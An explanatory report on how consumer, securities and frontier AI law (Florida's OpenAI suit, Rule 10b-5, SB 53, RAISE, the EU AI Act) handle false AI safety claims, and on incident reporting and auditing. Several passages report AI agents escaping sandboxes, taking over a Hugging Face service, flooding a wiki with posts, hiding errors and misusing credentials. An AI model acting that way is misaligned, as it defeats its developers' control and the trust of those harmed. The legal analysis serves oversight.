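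OpenAI's own warnings could help either side. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" when a user's input was unsafe. Florida cites this to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could cite it, along with the notice in ChatGPT that the chatbot can make mistakes, to show that it hid nothing. But a warning in a technical report is a poor defence to a claim about advertising, because few parents who see the advertisement will read the report.

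Florida also brings a separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against OpenAI, but not against Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" is enough for penalties under the state's consumer law, but fraud generally requires actual knowledge that the statement was false.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when the suit was filed (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). In a separate private suit over the shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Those arguments may be a good defense against a claim that OpenAI should have prevented a crime, but they don't address whether its advertising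 misled people.

So far the courts have decided only where to hear Florida's case against OpenAI. OpenAI tried to keep it out of state court, but in September a federal judge sent it back, finding that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the consumer claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists that request as still under deliberation.

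Among other things, Florida wants the court to forbid OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's lawyers argue the defendants have publicly endorsed restrictions and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". If the court granted that order, OpenAI would risk being held in contempt for a false claim about ChatGPT's safety, a more immediate threat than a penalty at the end of a long lawsuit.

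### What investors have to prove

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It covers shares in private companies as well as public ones. Only people who bought or sold shares can sue under it, so someone who is only a customer or neighbour cannot.

Suppose a developer announces, "We monitor every test of an experimental model," but it monitors only 60% of them. Later, agents escape from an unmonitored test and attack another company, and the developer's share price falls. An investor who sued would have to prove the following.

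- **A false statement or half-truth.** "Every test" is false, so this part is easy. "We monitor our tests" would be a half-truth if readers would take it to mean all of them. The statement does not have to appear in a financial document. A federal appeals court held in 1998 that even a drug company's advertisements in medical journals could support a claim, because investors follow such information.
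- **Materiality.** There must be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the truth significantly changed the total mix of information. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. A 5% chance of an incident that would halve the company's value could therefore be material.
- **Scienter.** The investor has to plead facts that make knowledge or recklessness at least as plausible as an innocent explanation, usually before getting access to the company's internal messages. Many courts will not simply combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement. If a press officer sincerely wrote "every test" while engineers knew better, the investor may lose.
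- **Reliance.** When shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume that the price reflected the false statement and that investors relied on the price. An investor in a private company usually has to prove that they personally relied on the claim.
- **Loss.** The investor must show that the falsehood caused the loss. If the shares fell from $100 to $80 in a week when comparable companies' shares fell 8%, about $12 of the $20 is left to explain, and the company will argue that other bad news caused some of that.

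A false safety claim never reaches the last step if nobody exposes it, or if investors do not react when it comes out, however dangerous it was to the public.

Unlike private investors, the SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss. When a company is offering or selling securities, the SEC can also use provisions that require it to prove only negligence.

### Vague, uncertain and missing statements

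Companies have several defences even when later events cast doubt on a statement. One is *puffery*, praise or assurance too vague for the law to treat as a factual claim. Courts often treat "we are committed to safety" as puffery because no reasonable investor would rely on it, but they can rule differently if the company also made specific claims. The coal company Massey Energy had told investors that safety was a priority and published a falling injury rate. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had understated the rate and concealed safety violations. The defendants argued that the statements were too vague to sue over, but a federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

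Opinions have some protection too. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had written in a share registration document that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. It can still create liability if the speaker does not believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. The Court gave the example of a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, investors would expect a developer that gives an opinion about its safeguards to have tested them.

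In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 over a *pure omission*, in which a company says nothing on a subject. They can still sue over half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by leaving out important facts. So a developer that never mentions its containment tests is better protected than one that describes only the successful ones, unless another law requires disclosure. In the EU, a company whose shares trade on a regulated market must generally publish, as soon as possible, inside information that would significantly affect their price, although it can sometimes delay.

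Congress has also protected public companies' forecasts in private suits. A company is generally not liable for a forecast if it included meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This protection does not cover claims about the present, even when they appear in the same sentence as a forecast. In "we monitor every test and expect no serious incidents", only the second half is a forecast. The statute excludes initial public offerings, although judges apply a similar doctrine of their own to forecasts with specific warnings.

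### What the SEC has punished

The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims have mostly been about whether the technology existed or did the work attributed to it. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that its predictions used its clients' data, but it had not built that capability.

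In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, when the great majority of orders needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty. Investors can't see from outside whether a person or a machine took an order, just as they can't check a developer's claim about its internal monitoring.

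The best precedent for a claim that a product was safe is the SEC's case against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public in a statement that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already identified the aircraft's flight-control software as a continuing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found negligence, which does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive investors. Because Boeing was answering a direct question about a particular plane after a fatal crash, its phrase is harder to dismiss as puffery than it would be on its own.

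Courts have had few chances to decide whether a frontier AI developer defrauded investors by overstating its models' safety. The closest rulings are again about cars. In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said that the company and Elon Musk had exaggerated the abilities and safety of its driver-assistance software. The judge did so partly because some of the statements were about future plans. Tesla later lost before California's motor vehicle department over the name "Autopilot", so the outcome can depend heavily on which law applies.

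### What developers tell the people who buy their shares

Google's parent company and Meta have had public shareholders for years, and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion when it listed on 12 June. Anthropic published its registration statement, known as an S-1, in October.

A company that registers shares for sale faces stricter rules than Rule 10b-5. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving scienter and, usually, without proving reliance. They can also sue over a pure omission if the rules required the company to include the missing information. A factual claim in an S-1 therefore deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post.

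SpaceX warned in its S-1 that xAI faced regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act and from frontier AI laws in California and New York, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). One example it gave was an Irish data protection inquiry, which The Jerusalem Post reports began in February amid worldwide scrutiny of Grok's sexualised images. X had told the public in January that it had introduced measures to stop such images. Both statements can be true, but only the filing addressed what the problem might still cost. A shareholder group complained to the SEC that the filing was itself incomplete because it did not mention the departure of several xAI co-founders (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)).

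Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs and reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains instead that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

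Both reactions are reasonable, because readers can't learn from a long list of risks how likely the company thinks each one is. Lawyers have reason to include every serious possibility, since a warning may protect the company later and does little harm when every competitor gives one too. Suppose 95% of developers with very dangerous systems would include a given warning, and so would 90% of those with safer ones. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer's systems were very dangerous should then raise that estimate to only 51% after seeing the warning.

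The warning also does not contradict Anthropic's marketing. The company tells customers that one current product, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while the warning to investors is about what AI could eventually do. There would be a conflict if, for example, a company claimed on a product page that a safeguard blocks an attack but disclosed in a filing that the safeguard had repeatedly failed to block it.

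Risk warnings can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on this basis. They alleged that it had kept referring investors to general warnings about security problems after finding a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ network. Alphabet had argued that it had fixed the flaw and had no duty to report it. An AI developer would face a similar claim if it warned investors that its agents "could" gain access to other companies' systems when it knew they already had.

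### Four sentences under both laws

| Sentence | Towards customers | Towards investors |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Usually puffery | Usually puffery |
| "We test every model before release" | A factual claim that needs evidence for every model; honest belief is no defence | Fraud if it is false and material and the company knew or was reckless |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Implies a reasonable basis, despite "we believe" | Lawful if sincere and fairly based, even if wrong |
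| "We will pause if the risk is too high" | Deceptive if the company never intended to, or had no way to do it | A forecast, often protected unless the speaker knew it was false |

Saying "We take safety seriously" can be legally risky, depending on the context. If a customer asked whether a developer had fixed a particular escape and the developer gave only that reply, a court might treat it as an assurance that the escape was fixed.

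"We test every model before release" is the easiest of the four to prove false, since one untested release is enough. But a developer can still argue about the words. It could call an upgrade a new mode of an existing model, much as Google did with Deep Think, or count a one-hour check as a test. The claim also doesn't cover models used only inside the company, since they are never "released". A developer would have much less room to argue if it said, "We ran our full set of biological and cybersecurity tests on each of the 12 models we released this year."

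Whether a company can lawfully say "we believe our safeguards are adequate" depends on what it knows. Suppose its security team had reported the week before that one in three attacks got past the safeguards. Even if its executives sincerely thought that rate was acceptable, an investor could argue that the statement was misleading without the figure, and a customer would have an even stronger argument.

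The promise to pause has two weaknesses. "Too high" has no fixed meaning, so the company can carry on and say the risk never reached that level. And if a company made the promise sincerely, changing its mind later, as Anthropic did in February 2026, does not make the original promise fraudulent. A developer could give the promise more legal force by adding a statement about its current practice, such as "Our head of safety has written authority to stop any training run, and used it in March." If that statement were false, nobody would have to argue about whether the company had intended to keep its promise.

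### How much extra trust the law justifies

Liability makes a claim more credible only if a false one is likely to be caught and heavily penalized. Suppose a false claim would bring a developer an extra $50 million in sales. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million for lying to lose money on average. If the chance is 5%, as it might be for a claim about internal monitoring, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. At $10,000 per violation, a court would have to count more than 100,000 violations to impose a penalty that large. Developers also risk their reputation, but only if someone finds out.

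In the earlier safeguard example, penalties that cut the rate of false assurances from 80% to 30% raised the regulator's belief in an assurance from 55% to 77%. Suppose liability has the same effect on specific claims about a product that customers can test, but cuts the rate only to 65% for specific claims about what happens inside the company. The regulator's belief in an internal claim would then rise only to 60%. Its belief in a vague assurance would stay at 55%, because the law hardly punishes vague assurances. These percentages are invented, but a regulator should expect the same ranking in real life.

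The two bodies of law also suit different claims. Consumer law works best for claims about how well a product works, because buyers plainly care about that and a state can test it. It may be hard to prove that a subscriber chose a chatbot because of how its maker isolates experimental models. Investors have more reason to care about that isolation, since a model's escape can bring lawsuits and new regulation, but under Rule 10b-5 they also have to prove scienter.

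Of the rules protecting customers and investors, the substantiation rule, which requires a developer to have evidence for its claims that experts would accept, is the most useful for honest mistakes. Fear of a fraud suit does little to improve an honest developer's tests, but this duty might do more. However, a developer can also meet it by saying less. If its lawyers replace "we monitor every test" with "we are committed to robust monitoring", customers and investors lose a claim they could have sued over, and the company can keep monitoring only 60% of its tests.

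## What do frontier AI laws do about false statements to the public and regulators?

Consumer and securities laws protect people who buy products or shares, but an AI catastrophe could harm people who bought neither. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws aimed at the most capable models. A false statement about catastrophic risk can be unlawful under California's law even if no customer or investor lost anything because of it.

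### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most duties apply only to large developers.

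A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside testers, protects model weights, and manages risks from its own staff's use of models. The law sets almost no minimum standards for these approaches, so a developer could arguably cover outside testing by writing "we consult outside experts where appropriate." But the developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

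When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

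Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the published version later.

Developers send other information only to California's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised totals in annual reports that begin in 2027.

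California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal services, but the state would have to show both deception and the increased risk of catastrophe to call that a critical safety incident.

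Whistleblowers are the state's best chance of learning what a developer has left out. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

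SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer who responds to alerts, but not a marketing writer who learns that a published claim is false. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises this narrowing. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or to an outside tester such as METR.

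### Which false statements are unlawful?

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to published documents, so both should cover interviews and confidential reports as well as system cards.

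An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that no model has left its sandbox, and later learns that one did. The exception should protect the company if its staff had searched the logs with a good detector that missed the escape. If its chief executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had looked, the statement was in good faith but hardly reasonable. The rule is stricter than investor fraud law and more lenient than consumer law, under which a sincere and careful company can still be liable. The legislature did not specify who has to prove good faith.

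Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill capped it at $10 million. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a penalty under it.

The state would need to prove more than 50 violations to make a lie worth $50 million in sales unprofitable, even if it were certain to catch the company. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a false sentence that a company repeats in ten blog posts might be one violation or ten.

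Large developers also face a penalty for failing to follow their frameworks, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that failure. So if a company wrongly claims to have done its safety tests, the state may find it easier to penalise the missing tests than the false claim.

The caption of the California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law but not SB 53. To apply SB 53's ban on false statements to OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes, the state would have to connect them to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and then overcome the good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law requires neither, but its penalty is only $2,500 per violation.

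### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed on 19 December 2025 with final amendments signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the rules for all frontier developers. Davis Polk describes the same good-faith exception as California's for large developers' statements about following their frameworks. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Summaries from before the amendments give the earlier limits of $10 million and $30 million. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in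 New York, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers what companies tell regulators. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, even if the developer was only negligent. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Fines for misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies have a lower cap, €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Misleading statements to the public fall mostly under EU consumer law.

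| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Fines for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| False statements covered | Those about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, to anyone | Much the same | Answers to the Commission's requests |
| Honest mistakes | Lawful if in good faith and reasonable | Lawful if in good faith and reasonable | Punishable if negligent |
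| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum European penalty is €1.2 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU's Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days. They may keep much of this information from the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and explain how they do so.

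*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while enabling government to check their claims. (One author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the office that receives reports under the law.) The law's provisions for checking are much less developed. SB 53 requires no outside audit and gives the state no new power to inspect a developer, so checking depends mainly on whistleblowers and on the attorney general's ordinary power to demand documents.

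### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

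GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework lists separate safeguards against misuse by customers and against *misalignment*, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards against misuse at length, including more than 3,500 hours of attacks by hired testers, but the dispute is about the safeguards against misalignment.

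The disputed line in OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards that meet the company's High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. It sets no condition on how independently the model can act. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

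That phrase does appear in the framework, but in the neighbouring column, which explains why hacking ability is dangerous. A model that could also act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI's reading therefore has some basis, since it makes sense to limit a safeguard to the situation that makes it necessary. But the same column describes another danger that does not depend on autonomy, and a reader would look for any exception in the column of requirements. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

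A second table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High ability in any of the main risk areas. Read literally, that covers GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could answer that the row applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it was less cautious about this than about hacking. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High hacking ability, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, it lacked robust tests, relied on substitutes, and treated the ability as absent because it had no evidence of it yet. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under its own reading.

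The card's evidence on long-range autonomy was mixed. In simulated attacks, OpenAI's staff saw results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI's testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios in one test by the outside security company Irregular. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy.

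Under the critics' reading, OpenAI would find it hard to show that it complied. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that such monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way that a formal report on internal safeguards would require. The company deserves credit for publishing this at release, before Midas accused it of anything, although the disclosure was deep in the card.

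The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No court has decided which reading is right.

### How loose wording protects a company

If California had sued over OpenAI's statement that it was complying, the state would first have had to persuade the court that the framework required the misalignment safeguards. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that it had sincerely and reasonably read the framework as not requiring them, which is easier to argue when the wording is more ambiguous. If the state had, say, a 60% chance of winning the first argument and a 50% chance of then winning the second, its chance of winning the case would be 30%. If it sued over the missing safeguards instead, it would need to win only the first argument, so its chance would be 60%.

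A company therefore gains legal protection by making vague commitments, and SB 53 does little to prevent this. A more precise commitment than the disputed line might read, "Before more than 100 employees use a model that we treat as High in cybersecurity, a monitor must be able to block its actions in real time, whatever its level of autonomy." A judge could decide from a usage log whether a developer had kept that commitment. But a developer that made it would take on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer commitments had avoided.

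Courts could shift some of that risk back to developers. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same reasoning would fit a safety framework, even though it isn't a contract. A court could also ask whether OpenAI's clarification was really a material change. If it was, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework within 30 days. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in future versions, but had not published a new version by August.

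In September, Midas made a second set of allegations that depend much less on interpretation. OpenAI had by then promised, in its Frontier Governance Framework, to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

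OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit regulators' requirements. OpenAI might have assigned tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of such assessments. It could also argue that the summary does not have to name the tier. Readers can look for the tiers in the system cards, but no one outside OpenAI can check what it meant by its framework in 2025. If each model counted as one violation, the state could collect at most $3 million.

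### Does liability make developers say less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The commenter adds that this reason is strongest when a company's view is unpopular, because a court or regulator may be more likely to call it misleading.

Suppose a candid paragraph about a safeguard's weaknesses is worth $20,000 to a developer in goodwill but has a 3% chance of being wrong and costing the company $1 million. The expected cost is $30,000, so the company's lawyers delete the paragraph. If the good-faith exception cuts the chance of a penalty to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $5,000 and the paragraph stays in. The exception makes false statements harder to punish, but it also protects a developer that makes an honest guess.

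Requiring developers to address certain topics also helps, because they can then be penalized for omitting them. A large developer can't lawfully release a new frontier model and publish nothing about its catastrophic risks, but it can cover a topic in a sentence or two. A rule that required particular facts, such as the number of tests run and the number in which the monitor was off, would make it harder to say so little.

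Confidential reporting removes another reason for companies to withhold information, the fear that competitors, attackers or customers will read their reports. But the public has to trust the state to notice false reports, and the annual totals published under SB 53 will hardly help outsiders check any one company's statements.

It is too early to measure the law's effect on candour. Anthropic's very long system card of June 2026 and OpenAI's damaging technical report on the Hugging Face attack both appeared after the law took effect, so liability has not stopped developers from publishing such documents. But nobody can measure how much lawyers removed before publication.

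### What happens when reporters are protected

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The US government responded with a system in which pilots and others report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot files a report within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976.

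Danish air traffic controllers used to report about 15 incidents a year, when a report could lead to punishment. In 2001 Denmark made reporting confidential and free of punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. The old figure must have missed most incidents, because the true number surely hadn't risen 60-fold. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, we can't tell from these figures which mattered more.

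American environmental law is a closer parallel to AI than pilots' reports of their own mistakes, because it deals with companies that report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the punitive part of a penalty if a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it, normally within 60 days. If the company didn't find the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA cuts that part by 75% instead. The company may still have to repay what it saved by breaking the rules, and repeated or seriously harmful violations don't qualify.

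The results are less encouraging than Denmark's. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported under this policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them.

Inspections can make reporting a violation cheaper than hiding it. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken its own framework, which could cost it $1 million in penalties, and there is a 20% chance that the state will find out anyway. Hiding the violation costs $200,000 on average. Reporting it in return for a 75% lower penalty costs $250,000, so the developer hides it. If inspections raise the chance of discovery to 40%, hiding costs $400,000 on average and the developer reports. A full waiver would make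 reporting worthwhile in both cases, but would also let developers off for careless violations as long as they confessed quickly.

SB 53 does not waive penalties for developers that report their own incidents. A developer that reports promptly gets confidentiality, but the attorney general can still penalise it if the report reveals that it broke its framework or made a false statement. California could reduce penalties for developers that report promptly and completely, and withhold the reduction from any whose report turned out to be misleading. The EPA's experience suggests that this would mostly bring in reports of small incidents unless the state also got better at finding large ones.

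### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

OpenAI set up its own reporting scheme in September 2026, after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet about. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

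The scheme is meant to cover incidents in training and testing as well as in released products, so it is much broader than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". The first six cases, in which models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, are the kind of near miss that aviation regulators want reported. OpenAI's competitors could learn from them without suffering the same failures.

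But OpenAI decides what counts as misaligned behaviour, which cases are serious enough to publish and how much detail to give. There may be a good explanation for the gap between its six published cases and the more than 80 losses of control that California says the company admitted, such as duplicates, trivial cases or a later search of old logs. Readers can't tell, because they don't know how many cases staff submitted or why OpenAI left any out.

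OpenAI could fix part of this without publishing more incidents. Each quarter, it could state how many reports staff filed and how many of those it published, rejected for each reason, or was still investigating. With those counts, outsiders would learn much more than they could from the published case studies alone. If OpenAI also wrote the scheme into its Frontier Governance Framework, at least for incidents that bear on catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require the company to follow it.

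Neither step would take the decision away from OpenAI. In aviation, a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline's permission. An AI developer's engineers could similarly send incident reports to an outside body that removed their names and published what it thought other developers needed to know. SB 53 partly allows this, because any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The researchers who found the wiki posts could have reported them, but 17,000 unwanted posts that injured nobody would probably not have met the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking the state to strengthen it in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A broader definition of a reportable incident would be a good start, since it would leave less of the decision to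 the company.

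## How can auditors test a developer's statement instead of relying on it?

For more than a century, financial auditors have dealt with statements from managers who know a company's accounts better than any outsider and usually want the accounts to look good. Auditors still ask for these statements, but they check them against other evidence. AI auditors can use much of this method, though they have less access, fewer agreed standards and a subject that changes much faster.

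### What management's word is worth

A *management representation* is a written statement by a company's managers to its auditor, for example that they have disclosed every fraud they know about. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its rule on representations, now called AS 2805, they are part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. Under the international standard, ISA 580, they are necessary but never sufficient on their own.

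Financial auditors have a company's managers sign letters partly to put spoken assurances in writing and reduce misunderstanding. An older PCAOB text gives the example of deals with related parties, such as a supplier that the chief executive's brother owns. The auditor searches for such deals and, even if the company seems to have disclosed them properly, asks the managers to confirm it in writing. The letter makes the managers answerable for what a diligent outsider can't find, since an officer of a listed company who knowingly misleads its auditor breaks federal securities rules. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion.

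Sometimes a statement from management is almost the only evidence an auditor has, as when the question is whether managers intend to close a division. Similarly, only an AI developer's leaders know whether they intend to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous. Logs don't record that intention, but an auditor can check whether the budget and the training schedule leave room for a pause.

### Which evidence is strongest?

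PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. It also ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.

Suppose a developer says no agent left its sandbox in June. Applied to AI, these rules give roughly this order, from strongest to weakest.

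1. Direct testing. The auditor puts an agent in the same sandbox and tries to get it out.
2. Original logs. The auditor reads the network records for June on the system that made them, not a summary that staff prepared.
3. Records from third parties. A cloud provider or another website may have recorded traffic from the developer's servers.
4. Interviews. An engineer on duty in June describes what happened.
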